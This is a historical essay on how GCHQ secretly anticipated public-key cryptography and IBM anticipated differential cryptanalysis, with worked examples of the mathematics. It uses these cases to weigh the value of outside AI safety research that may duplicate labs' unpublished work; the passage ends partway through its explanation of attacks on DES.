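# Secret Prior Discovery of Public-Key Cryptography and Differential Cryptanalysis, and What It Suggests about Unpublished Safety Research in AI Labs

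## The two cases and the argument they are used to test

Public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis are two central ideas of modern cryptography, the science of keeping communications private and authentic. Researchers working in secret discovered both first. Academic researchers without access to that work later rediscovered and published them.

In public-key cryptography, the recipient of a message publishes the key for locking it and keeps only the unlocking key private. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed this in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in 1977 with the RSA scheme. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, already had the idea and a way to carry it out. *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis's account of his work there, dates the first workable scheme to a secret report that his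 colleague Clifford Cocks wrote in November 1973. GCHQ released the account only in December 1997, days after Ellis died, according to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998). Diffie has accepted the claim to parallel invention, according to *Going to war over prime numbers* (Times Higher Education).

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference passes through the cipher. The public learned of the method around 1990, mainly from *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990), which applied it to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the United States adopted as a national standard in 1977. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, later disclosed that the IBM team had known of the attack by 1974, about sixteen years before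 the public did. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) also lists the features of DES that the team chose to resist it.

The companies that build the most capable AI models do part of their safety research in private. This has made it a practical question how much a public discovery is worth if somebody has already made it privately. The cryptographic cases can serve as a test because they are old enough and enough about them is now public.

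### Ciphers, keys and the trouble of delivering keys

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, and back again. It also takes a key, which in a modern cipher is a string of bits or a large number. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) defines a cryptographic system as a family of reversible transformations S_K, one for each key K. The sender computes the ciphertext C = S_K(P) from the plaintext P and sends C, which is all an eavesdropper on the line sees. The receiver, who also holds K, applies the inverse transformation to C to recover P.

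Cryptographers assume that the eavesdropper knows the procedure too. Anyone who gets hold of a cipher machine can study it, and commercial users need a common public standard. The secrecy therefore has to depend entirely on the key. An eavesdropper can always try every key in turn, so a cipher needs a great many keys. DES has 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion. A cipher of this kind is usually defined as good if no attack takes less work than trying every key.

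Sender and receiver must both hold K before the first message goes out, and they cannot send K over the line they are trying to protect. They need a second, safer channel, such as a courier or registered mail. Diffie and Hellman give the example of a weekly courier who brings the keys for a telephone line. The courier is trustworthy but far too slow to carry the conversation itself, so they need a cipher.

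Armies had long used this arrangement, and Ellis recalls that in the 1960s managing vast quantities of key material was "a headache for the armed forces". According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Ellis first thought of public-key cryptography as a way to save money on sharing keys. An army's chain of command limits who needs to talk to whom, but a commercial network has no such limit, as Hellman pointed out in 1978 in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography*. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n users needs its own key, so a hundred users need 4,950 keys and a million need almost 500 billion. Two firms that have never dealt with each other will also want to communicate immediately, without waiting for a key to arrive by post. A central office could share one key with each user and issue a new key for every conversation, but then all the users would have to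 trust the office and rely on nobody breaking into it.

Banks encountered the problem through cash machines. In Coppersmith's description, the machine sends the customer's request to a central computer, which checks the balance and sends back a message authorising the payment. A thief who taps the wire can record that message and resend it until the machine is empty. Encryption helps if the bank includes the date and time in each message before encrypting it, so that an old authorisation no longer passes. But the machine and the computer must then hold the same key, and somebody has to install it and guard it at both ends, for every machine the bank owns. In the early 1970s, a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt cash-machine data, and DES grew out of that request.

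Hellman likens an ordinary cipher to a strongbox with a combination lock. The two parties agree on the combination beforehand, and either can lock or open the box. A public-key system is like a strongbox with two combinations, one that locks it and another that opens it. The owner can print the locking combination in a directory, so no courier is needed to deliver a secret one. Anyone can then lock a message inside, and only the owner can get it out.

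Two related ideas, key exchange and digital signatures, also matter for the history. A key exchange lets two people who share no secret agree on one over a line that others can hear. They can then use it as the key of an ordinary cipher. A digital signature is a number attached to a message that anyone can check but only the signer could have made. Diffie and Hellman wanted signatures because business relies on signed contracts, and an ordinary cipher cannot settle a dispute between the two people who share its key. A dishonest stockbroker could forge a client's order, or a client could disown a real one after it lost money.

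### Block ciphers, and the work of breaking them

Like other conventional ciphers, DES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It is a block cipher, which means that it divides the message into blocks of fixed size, 64 bits each, and scrambles each block as a whole. In a good block cipher, a small change to the input produces a large change in the output. DES achieves this by repeating a fairly simple operation sixteen times, in steps called rounds. In each round, eight small lookup tables called S-boxes each take in six bits and give out four. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that linear equations cannot describe, and they provide most of its strength.

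Cryptanalysis is the craft of breaking ciphers. Cryptanalysts grade attacks by how much the attacker has to work with:

- In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has nothing except intercepted messages.
- In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has the readable version of some of them. A company that encrypts a press release and publishes it a week later has handed over exactly that.
- In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages and gets them encrypted under the unknown key.

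Diffie and Hellman describe a military case in which a chosen-plaintext attack could arise. A radar station identifies friendly aircraft by sending each one a challenge, which the aircraft encrypts and returns. When an aircraft is over enemy territory, the enemy can send it challenges of their choosing and study the replies. Differential cryptanalysis is an attack of this kind.

Designing ciphers and breaking them are separate jobs that depend on the same knowledge. The one-time pad has a complete proof of security, but its key has to be as long as the message, which is impractical for most uses. Confidence in nearly every other cipher comes from the failure of capable people to break it, and a designer who does not know an attack can resist it only by luck. Someone who does know the attack can build ciphers that withstand it, and can also read the traffic of people whose ciphers do not.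 Coppersmith gives this as the reason for the silence about DES. The technique worked against many ciphers, and explaining the design would have revealed the technique and weakened the advantage that the United States held over other countries.

### The institutions

GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, gathers intelligence from communications for the British government. Ellis, Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked in its Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), which supplied secure codes to the government and the armed forces.

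The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American counterpart and has the same two duties, breaking other people's codes and protecting American ones. These duties can conflict. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a short history from the NSA's history centre, quotes a 1979 article in which the agency mathematician Robert Kibler worried that public-key schemes would make commercial devices more secure and so make the work of the agency's codebreakers harder.

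The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was the civilian agency that set technical standards for the US government. It began a computer security project in 1972, when there was little commercial or academic expertise in encryption, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. The bureau asked for candidate ciphers in 1973, received none that met its criteria, and asked again in 1974. It also asked the NSA to help evaluate the submissions.

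IBM answered the second call with the cipher that became DES. Its position was odd because it was a private company designing a product for banks and other civilian users, yet after talks with the NSA its mathematicians kept some of their knowledge secret for reasons of national security.

Secrecy was normal in professional cryptography. Ellis writes that most scientists want to publish first because their work gains value by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible about it. Professionals therefore work in closed communities, large enough for colleagues to check one another's work, and reveal results only for historical accuracy, once secrecy has no further benefit. Outsiders had no way to look up whether a result already existed, so Diffie and Hellman did not know in 1976 that GCHQ had already discovered public-key cryptography.

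### The argument under test

It is tempting to draw a deflating lesson from this history and to carry it over to AI. An AI lab, here, is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. The argument then runs:

1. Insiders already had the result.
2. A result that insiders already have gains nothing by being found again in public.
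3. So the outside discoverers deserve little credit.
4. The same holds for outside AI safety research that repeats a lab's unpublished work.

The first premise is a matter of historical record, but "result" can mean an idea, a scheme that works on paper, or a product in daily use. Insiders may have one of these without the others, or only part of what outsiders later publish.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, a claim about consequences that history can help test. If it is true of public-key cryptography, the world would be about as well off if the papers of 1976 and 1977 had never been published, since GCHQ had the mathematics either way. Whether "gains nothing" is true also depends on whose gain is meant, because an intelligence agency, a bank and a student of mathematics do not have the same access to a secret report.

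Premise 3 moves from value to credit, but someone may deserve full credit for hard, independent work that turned out to change very little. Value is more useful than credit for deciding what to work on next.

Premise 4 is an analogy, and whether it holds is partly independent of the other premises. AI labs might differ from GCHQ and IBM in ways that make the conclusion true for AI but false for cryptography, or the reverse.

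*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 inquiry that draws on conversations with current and former lab employees, concludes with confidence that the leading labs keep at least some safety research internal. It tentatively attributes most of this to ordinary causes such as lack of time. Whatever the cause, outside researchers choosing a project have to guess what the labs are doing, usually with little information. They may spend a year on something a lab finished the previous spring, or leave an obvious problem alone because they assume a lab is working on it, when perhaps nobody is.

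A toy calculation shows how much the argument depends on the second premise. Suppose a doctoral student is choosing between two projects. The first is an obvious direction, worth 3 units if no lab has done it. The second is an obscure one that no lab would pursue, worth 1 unit. Let p be the probability that a lab already has the first result. If a repeated result is worth nothing, the first project has an expected value of 3(1 − p), and the student should choose the obscure one once p rises above two thirds. If a repeated result instead keeps some fraction r of its value, the first project is worth 3(1 − p + pr). With r at one half, the obvious project is worth 1.5 units even if the student is certain that a lab already has the result, so it is still the better choice. The same calculation applies to a funder deciding between two grant applications.

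The student cannot look up p and has little evidence about r. In the cryptographic cases, the insiders did have the central results, so p was effectively 1, and the decades since then give some evidence about r.

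## What GCHQ had discovered, and what it had not

The first premise, that insiders already had the result, depends on what counts as the same discovery. Two groups can have the same idea while only one finds a way to carry it out, or find the same method but see different uses for it. GCHQ's mathematicians wrote internal reports on public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1976. Several are now public and detailed enough to compare with what the academics published.

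### Ellis's proof that it was possible

In the 1960s Ellis believed, like everyone else, that two people could communicate securely only if they shared some secret beforehand. The recipient has to be able to do something that an interceptor cannot, and only prior knowledge seemed to make that possible. Ellis recalls that nobody looked for an alternative because one seemed clearly impossible.

A wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories changed his mind. The final report on Project C43, dated October 1944 and by an author he could not identify, described a way to protect speech on a telephone line. The recipient adds noise to the line while the sender talks. The recipient knows exactly what noise he added, so he can subtract it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even with an identical receiver at the same point on the line, and if he adds more noise, he blocks the message and gives himself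 away. The method was too awkward for practical use, but it did not require sender and recipient to agree on anything in advance.

Ellis saw that the old rule did not apply to the scheme because the recipient took part in the encryption, which only the sender does in an ordinary cipher. He then asked whether the recipient of a digital message could help encrypt it just by sending digits back to the sender. In bed one night, he proved in a few minutes that this was possible.

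Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, starts from the observation that any cipher machine is equivalent to a look-up table that lists the output for every possible input. If tables with the right properties can exist, so can a machine. His system has three tables, and the interceptor may own copies of them all:

1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the table M1 and finds x. He sends x to the sender.
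2. The sender looks up x and the message p in the table M2 and finds z. She sends z back.
3. The recipient looks up k and z in the table M3 and reads off p.

M1 holds the numbers from 1 to n in random order. M2 has a column for each x, and each column holds all the possible ciphertexts in a different random order. To fill the column of M3 for a given k, whoever compiles the table finds the matching x in M1, takes column x of M2 and inverts it, so that it lists the message for each ciphertext.

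Suppose M1 turns 1, 2 and 3 into 3, 1 and 2, and column 3 of M2 turns the messages A, B and C into B, C and A. The recipient picks k = 1 and sends x = 3. To send A, the sender looks it up in column 3 and sends the result, B. Column 1 of M3 undoes column 3 of M2, so the recipient looks up B there and reads A.

An interceptor who has seen 3 and B can search column 3 of M2 for B, or search M1 for 3 to find k. Either search is quick with three entries, but a message of 100 bits, about twenty letters, has 2^100 possible values, and the random order rules out any shortcut. The interceptor therefore has to search through the possible messages or the possible keys, whichever are fewer, and the users can make both numbers as large as they like.

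Ellis raised the obvious objection himself. With 100-bit messages and keys, the square tables would have 2^200 entries, and it seems unfair to rule out a search of 2^100 steps by an attacker while allowing the users a much larger table. He replied that nobody was proposing to build the tables. The proof showed only that such a system was logically possible, and he called it an existence theorem.

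He also worked out that a practical version needed an M2 that was easy to reverse for someone who knew k and infeasible to reverse for anyone else. One promising approach was to find a process reversible only by someone who knew the inverse of some other function, and to use that function as M1. Attempts along these lines had failed, though some had seemed "tantalisingly near to success".

Diffie and Hellman were in much the same position in June 1976, when they presented their first paper on the subject at a conference. As Bomgardner explains, they proposed a public enciphering process E and a secret deciphering process D, but did not yet know how to build a pair in which E would not reveal D. The idea discovered in secret therefore closely matches the one discovered in public.

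### Cocks's scheme and RSA

GCHQ lacked a practical method for almost four years. Some of Ellis's colleagues thought the idea was crazy and that there must be a reason it could not work. Cocks joined in 1973 without finishing his doctorate in number theory, and his mentor, Nick Patterson, described the problem to him in purely mathematical terms. Cocks needed a function that was easy to compute and hard to undo. He thought of multiplying large primes and had the outline of a method that evening, according to Chalkdust. He attributes some of his success to not knowing how many people had already tried.

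*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a method that uses remainders. The expression "a mod b" means the remainder when a is divided by b.

1. The receiver picks two primes P and Q, checks that neither divides the other minus one, and sends the product N = PQ to the sender.
2. The sender has a message M, a number smaller than N. She computes the ciphertext C = M^N mod N and sends it.
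3. The receiver finds a number P' for which P × P' leaves remainder 1 on division by Q − 1, and a number Q' for which Q × Q' leaves remainder 1 on division by P − 1.
4. He computes C^P' mod Q, which is the remainder of M on division by Q, and C^Q' mod P, which is its remainder on division by P. Only one number below N has both remainders, and that number is M.

As an example with small numbers, let P = 7 and Q = 11, so N = 77, and let the message be 2. The sender computes 2^77 mod 77 and gets 18. The receiver finds P' = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21 leaves remainder 1 on division by 10, and Q' = 5, because 11 × 5 = 55 leaves remainder 1 on division by 6. The receiver then computes 18^3 mod 11 and 18^5 mod 7, and gets 2 both times. The only number below 77 that leaves remainder 2 on division by both 11 and 7 is 2, so the receiver has recovered the message.

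The decryption works because the powers of 2 repeat every ten steps modulo 11. The ciphertext 18 is congruent to 2^77, so 18^3 is congruent to 2^231. Since 231 is one more than a multiple of ten, 2^231 is congruent to 2.

An eavesdropper sees 77 and 18 but needs the factors 7 and 11 to find the two decryption exponents. Factorising 77 is easy, but factorising large numbers is much harder. Cocks estimated that encryption and decryption take roughly (log N)^2 or (log N)^3 steps, while factorising N takes about N^(1/4). For a hundred-digit N, that is about ten million steps for the users and 10^25 for the interceptor. Cocks added that the interceptor knows the encryption process and so could produce any number of plaintext-ciphertext pairs. This is true of every public-key system, so each has to be secure against chosen-plaintext attacks.

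In RSA, the receiver publishes N and a second number, e. The sender computes C = M^e mod N, and the receiver computes M = C^d mod N, where d × e leaves remainder 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). Cocks's scheme is a special case of RSA, because setting e equal to N gives exactly his encryption step. In the example, e = 77 gives d = 53, and 18^53 mod 77 is again 2.

The free choice of e makes encryption faster in RSA. With e = 7, the sender computes 2^7 mod 77 = 51, a much shorter calculation than 2^77 mod 77, and the saving is very large for numbers of realistic size. RSA also uses one operation for both encryption and decryption, which simplifies the equipment. Cocks's scheme decrypts faster because the receiver works with the two small primes separately, a shortcut that RSA users later adopted. Ellis calls the differences between the two schemes superficial, which is fair as far as encryption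 goes.

Cocks's scheme also fits the 1970 proof exactly. The secret k is the pair of primes, x is their product, M1 is multiplication and M2 is raising the message to the power N. The interceptor would have to invert multiplication, as in the approach that Ellis had thought promising.

### Williamson's two schemes

Malcolm Williamson produced two schemes that many accounts conflate. Dr. Dobb's Journal, for example, dates an algorithm "remarkably similar to Diffie-Hellman" to 1974, but the scheme he wrote up that year uses related mathematics for a different purpose.

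Williamson's January 1974 report, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, describes a way to send a message in three passes without anyone having to send a key. It works like sending a box that takes two padlocks. The sender locks the message in the box with her padlock and sends it. The recipient adds his own padlock and sends the box back. The sender removes her padlock and sends the box again, and the recipient removes his and opens it.

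For the padlocks, Williamson used powers, because raising a number to the power k and then l gives the same result as l and then k. With the prime 23 and the message 2, the sender picks k = 3 and sends 2^3 = 8. The recipient picks l = 5 and returns 8^5 mod 23 = 16. The sender undoes her own power by raising 16 to the power 15, because 3 × 15 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 22, and sends the result mod 23, which is 9. The recipient undoes his power by raising this 9 to the power 9, and recovers 2.

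Williamson showed that anyone who could work out exponents from powers, now called the discrete logarithm problem, could read the message. He could not show the converse, and left open the possibility that an interceptor might find an easier way. He also noted that the method required sending three bits for every bit of message.

*Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 10 August 1976) describes the second scheme, which takes two passes. Both parties and the interceptor know a starting number x. One party picks a secret number a and sends x^a, and the other picks b and sends x^b. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, and both arrive at x^(ab). For example, if they work modulo the prime 23 with x = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, they send 4 and 10 and both end up with 18. Neither party chose 18, so the exchange cannot carry a message by itself,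 but the shared number can serve as a key.

This is Diffie–Hellman key exchange. According to Ellis, the only difference is that Diffie and Hellman worked modulo a prime, while Williamson allowed other finite fields, which are number systems with similar arithmetic.

No dated document from before August 1976 contains Williamson's two-pass scheme. Ellis writes that Williamson thought of it much earlier than he wrote it up, and Williamson himself calls his note a "much-delayed response" to some calculations on the cost of equipment. By August, GCHQ also knew that outsiders were close. Bomgardner describes a classified paper of July 1976 in which Ellis discussed the June conference paper and judged, wrongly, that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their proposal work. Williamson cannot have taken the method from the conference paper, which did not contain it. Still, the documents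 are evidence of a lead of only about three months over the publication of *New Directions in Cryptography*, and the case for a longer one depends on what Ellis remembered in 1987.

Later honours have confused the dates further. ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, a proposal for a commemorative plaque, gives 1969 for Ellis, 1974 for Cocks and 1975 for Williamson, but none of these years matches the dates on their surviving reports.

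### What the secret side lacked

The largest gap is the digital signature. None of the four reports by Ellis, Cocks and Williamson mentions signatures, and neither does Ellis's history, although Cocks's scheme already contained the necessary arithmetic. To sign the message 2, the owner of the primes 7 and 11 could have applied the decryption step to it. Since 2^3 mod 11 = 8 and 2^5 mod 7 = 4, the signature is 74, the number below 77 with those two remainders. Anyone can compute 74^77 mod 77 and get 2 back, but producing 74 requires knowing the primes. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman thought signatures important enough to put them first in the title of their 1977 memorandum, "A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems".

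GCHQ's silence on signatures strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that it had not discovered them. CESG, the part of GCHQ where the three men worked, chose which papers to release, and Ellis's July 1976 paper was not among them. Ellis also said he would leave specific applications out of his history, and signatures might count as one. But signatures were common knowledge by 1987, and he took care to say which other public inventions GCHQ had and had not anticipated.

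The three reports also don't describe a public directory, a printed list from which a stranger could take a key, which was the feature that made the idea attractive for commerce. In Ellis's scheme, the recipient generates a random k and sends the resulting x to one particular sender. In Cocks's, the receiver likewise sends N to the sender, though Cocks adds that it is safe to use the same N for many numbers. Williamson writes of two "link ends". These descriptions fit a military line between two known stations.

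Impersonation is a related difficulty, because an interceptor who can alter the traffic can replace the receiver's N with a product of his own primes and read the reply. Ellis had considered impostors in 1970, but in the telephone scheme they do little harm because their noise only blocks the message. By December 1977, according to his paper "The Authentication Problem", many people feared that "spoofing" might make non-secret encryption unusable. Cryptography Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, quotes the paper from a copy the NSA released. One remedy is for a trusted authority to sign each user's key with the kind of signature the academics had already published.

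Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer writing in Dr. Dobb's Journal, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics without understanding its significance. His reasoning is that soldiers receive their keys through the chain of command and have no need to talk to strangers, so the British never saw non-secret encryption as a solution to key distribution. Schneier is wrong about key distribution, though he may well be right about strangers. The 1970 report, which was not available to him in its original form, names "remote key setting" as "one very profitable use". Ralph Benjamin, a senior scientist at GCHQ, also recalled judging the idea most important for military use, since units that could share keys electronically would have an advantage in a fast-moving situation.

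Other omissions mattered less. Ellis says that GCHQ did not anticipate the knapsack schemes, which Ralph Merkle and Hellman introduced in 1977. These schemes rely on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a long list add up to a given total, and Ellis adds that their security proved weak. GCHQ also did not claim to have discovered the ElGamal algorithm, a later public-key system built on the same arithmetic as Diffie–Hellman.

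GCHQ also lacked confidence in what it had discovered. Williamson opens his 1976 note by saying that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he had no proof that his method was secure. He recognised that ordinary ciphers had no such proof either, but the lack of one still worried him. He hoped that someone who knew more number theory would choose suitable values for the field, and he regretted that he could not follow the published work on computational complexity, the study of how many steps a calculation needs. Duncan Campbell, who wrote the account in Times Higher Education, points out that an academic in the same position could have asked the best specialists in the world.

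The first premise is therefore true of encryption without a shared secret and of the mathematics behind RSA. It is also true of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, though the documents do not show clearly how much earlier GCHQ discovered it. On the available evidence, the premise is false of digital signatures, which were half of what the academics published.

### Why GCHQ did not use it

GCHQ told its intelligence allies about Cocks's scheme and studied how to build it. Cocks told Chalkdust that the agency decided, "quite correctly at the time", against building it because of the cost. The whole point was to save money on keys, but the computers of the period would have needed special-purpose hardware and would still have been very slow.

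In a 1976 note, Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to complete one exchange, which would yield 1,600 bits of key. He meant to add the key to the message digit by digit, so each bit of key would protect one bit of text. At five bits a letter, five minutes of computing would protect about 320 letters. He thought special hardware could reach the speed of a telegraph.

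The same 1,600 bits would have supplied 28 DES-length keys, each of which could protect a lot of traffic. Five minutes is tolerable for that purpose, especially compared with waiting for a courier. So how expensive the method was depended partly on what GCHQ wanted it for. Cocks's explanation remains plausible, since two minicomputers and a trained staff at every link would have cost a lot in 1976 even if they produced few keys.

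Campbell instead thinks the discovery stagnated because its inventors never understood its significance and lacked the confidence to develop it. The two explanations are compatible, and Williamson's note supports both, since it contains cost calculations as well as doubts about the theory. Progress was slow. In December 1977, almost eight years after his proof and after the academics had published, Ellis wrote that non-secret encryption had only just reached the stage where people were considering applications.

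### How reliable the British claim is

Ellis wrote his history in 1987, according to the introduction reproduced in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Gutmann, 1997), a message to a cryptographers' mailing list. GCHQ considered publishing the history then but held back amid the uproar over *Spycatcher*, the memoir of former MI5 officer Peter Wright. Ten years later, Cocks was due to give a public talk on a new public-key idea. GCHQ expected questions about his past work and decided to release the story first. *Times Higher Education* dates the release to 16 December 1997, the day of Gutmann's message, but *Dr. Dobb's Journal* dates it to 1 December.

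The public received retyped text on a website, and CESG would not supply copies of the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" because outsiders could not check whether anyone had changed the wording or the dates. According to Cryptography Stack Exchange, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson suggested that officials might have altered the papers during declassification to credit them to CESG and conceal GCHQ's involvement.

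The retyping certainly introduced mistakes. A contributor to a 2003 discussion, *Pre-cursor to Non-Secret Encryption*, complained that "X to the power N" had become "X N". Williamson's note has a similar slip. It gives the time for one basic step of the calculation as 25 milliseconds, but at that speed an exchange would take nearly four days. Only 25 microseconds fits his total of five minutes, so the typist probably lost the Greek letter that stands for "micro". Careless copying produces errors like these, and they do not suggest forgery.

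Williamson wrote in January 1974 that Cocks's method needed two bits of traffic for every bit of message, but nothing in Cocks's note implies such a ratio. Williamson may have been counting the transmission of N, or he may have seen a fuller version of the note that remains secret.

Better evidence became available in March 2016, when GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, gave a speech at MIT. The agency published two of Ellis's papers from 1970 to accompany the speech, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*. One is a scan of *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, marked SECRET on every page. The other deals with analogue signals such as speech. GCHQ also released a scan of Cocks's note. A contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange compared the scans with the retyped versions and found differences only in layout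 and a few typing errors.

Scans from GCHQ come from the party making the claim, so the American records are stronger evidence. On 15 October 1976, before *New Directions in Cryptography* was in print, Andrew Arenth of the NSA wrote a memorandum on the damage done by the academic work. According to Bomgardner, Arenth credited non-secret encryption based on discrete logarithms to a top-secret paper that Williamson wrote in 1974. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013), quoting the document archive Cryptome, reports that a secret NSA review of 1986 also cites Ellis, Williamson and Cocks, eleven years before the release. These records make it very unlikely that the story was invented in 1997.

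Diffie, who had the most to lose, had long suspected that intelligence agencies had made the discovery first. He heard as much in the early 1980s, and in 1982 he went to Cheltenham and took Ellis to a pub. Accounts of the evening differ. In the classified memo Ellis wrote afterwards, Diffie suddenly asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, and Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" In the journalist Steven Levy's version, which The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* repeats, Ellis conceded, "you did more with it than we did". Ellis had good reason to leave such a remark out of a report to his superiors. In either version Diffie left without details, but by 1999 he accepted that the British had made the discovery independently.

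The evidence leaves little doubt about Ellis's proof, Cocks's scheme and Williamson's three-pass scheme. Only the early date for the two-pass scheme still depends on recollection.

### Claims of an earlier discovery at the NSA

Some former American officials have said that the NSA had public-key cryptography before GCHQ did. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the agency, said so in a speech but offered no evidence. Times Higher Education reported that he dated the discovery to "the early seventies", but the computer scientist Steven Bellovin understood him to mean a decade before Diffie and Hellman, according to *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Peterson, 2013). If the discovery dates from the early 1970s, the NSA could have learned of the idea from the British, whereas the earlier date would make it an independent invention of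 the 1960s.

In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered electronic or mechanical locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons held in NATO countries. At a conference in 1993 Jim Frazer, a retired NSA cryptographer, said this memorandum had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography. Gus Simmons, a weapons-security specialist from Sandia Laboratories, nodded in agreement, although minutes earlier he had told the audience that he first learned of the subject from a column in *Scientific American*.

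Bellovin's colleague Matt Blaze obtained a censored copy of the papers, and the declassified parts do not mention public-key methods. In an attached note, however, Kennedy's science adviser wrote that the equipment would "deter" unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. Bellovin reads this as a wish to be able to prove afterwards who had given an order, which digital signatures can do. That one word is weak evidence, because an ordinary lock also deters people, and a conventional cipher is enough to control the arming of a weapon. Reinhold (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, doubted that the computers of 1962 could have run public-key methods in such a device. Bellovin (2004) himself noted that Frazer's account conflicts with the better-documented British one.

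Supporters also point to the STU-III, a secure telephone that used public-key cryptography. The NSA did not have it built until the 1980s, but work on it may have started in the mid-1970s, and the agency would have wanted years to test such a new technique. GCHQ had already shared Cocks's scheme with its allies by the mid-1970s, however, so the telephone does not show that the Americans discovered public-key cryptography independently.

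The NSA's own records suggest otherwise. In a 1976 memorandum, Arenth traced the idea to Williamson and, in Bomgardner's account, mentioned no American predecessor. Kibler, the agency mathematician, wrote in 1979 of ideas once known "(as we suppose) only to us", which shows that the NSA had the knowledge but not where it originated. In 2021 the agency admitted the three British mathematicians to its Hall of Honor, and NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits their work with the discovery, although it mistakenly attributes the factoring scheme to Ellis. A small, closely guarded group inside the NSA might have found the idea without Arenth or the agency's historians hearing of it. But nobody has produced a document from such a group, so Ellis's remains the earliest discovery supported by evidence.

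## What IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis

GCHQ recorded its knowledge of public-key cryptography in secret reports, which historians can now compare with the public papers. IBM used its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to design a cipher that was published in 1975, but the reasons for the design remained secret. Most of the evidence about those reasons is testimony, and the witnesses disagree about what the NSA contributed. The cipher itself is better evidence on some points, but interpreting it requires some understanding of how the attack works and how the designers resisted it.

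### How DES scrambles a block

DES splits each block into two halves of 32 bits. In each of the sixteen rounds, the right half goes through a scrambling function, the result combines with the left half, and the halves swap places. The combining operation is XOR, which compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Applying the same XOR twice restores the original, so a receiver who has the key can run the rounds backwards whatever the scrambling function is. The security of the cipher depends on that function, which has four steps:

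1. It arranges the 32 bits into eight overlapping groups of six, one for each S-box. Each group shares its first two bits with one neighbour and its last two with the other.
2. It XORs each group with six bits of the key. Every round uses its own selection of 48 bits from the 56-bit key.
3. Each S-box looks up its six bits in a table and gives out four.
4. Fixed wiring rearranges the 32 output bits, so that the four bits from any one S-box go to several different S-boxes in the next round.

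An analyst who knows the message but not the key can't follow the message far through the cipher, because the cipher mixes unknown key bits into the data before every S-box.

### Why the key cancels

Differential cryptanalysis gets round this by tracking only where two messages differ. XOR with a key flips the message bits wherever the key has a 1. Both messages go through under the same key, so the same positions flip in both and the difference between them doesn't change. Suppose the bits on their way into an S-box are 000000 in one message and 110100 in the other, and the six key bits are 101101. XOR turns them into 101101 and 011001. The attacker knows neither string, but they still differ by 110100. In symbols, (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ stands for XOR.

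The S-box comes next, and here the attacker can no longer be certain. The 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs that differ by 110100, and different pairs can give different output differences. Coppersmith reports that for the first S-box only eight of the sixteen possible output differences occur, and one of them, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs, where an even spread would give it two. An attacker who guesses 0010 is therefore right a quarter of the time, whatever the key is.

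The attacker chains such guesses into a pattern that predicts the difference after every round, and multiplies their probabilities to estimate how often a pair of messages will follow it. This treats the S-boxes as independent, which is not quite true, but Coppersmith says the error is immaterial. The attacker then obtains encryptions of many pairs with the right starting difference and looks for ciphertexts that differ in the predicted way.

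A pair that followed the pattern reveals information about the key. Suppose that in the last round its inputs to the first S-box differed by 110100 and its outputs by 0010. Only eight input pairs have these differences, and they contain sixteen of the 64 possible inputs. The ciphertext reveals the message bits that entered the last round, so each possible input corresponds to one value of the six key bits, which leaves sixteen of the 64 candidate values. Another pair with different message bits gives a different list of sixteen. The true value is on every list, and a few more pairs leave only one or two candidates.

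### The best pattern against DES

The best pattern Coppersmith describes involves three neighbouring S-boxes, where the inputs from the two messages differ by 000011, 110010 and 101100 respectively. Neighbouring S-boxes share two input bits, so the last two bits of each difference must match the first two of the next. The shared bits here are 11 and then 10. The other five S-boxes receive the same input from both messages.

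The attacker wants each of the three boxes to give the same output for two different inputs. This happens for 7 of the 32 input pairs at the first box, 4 at the second and 5 at the third, so the combined probability is 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

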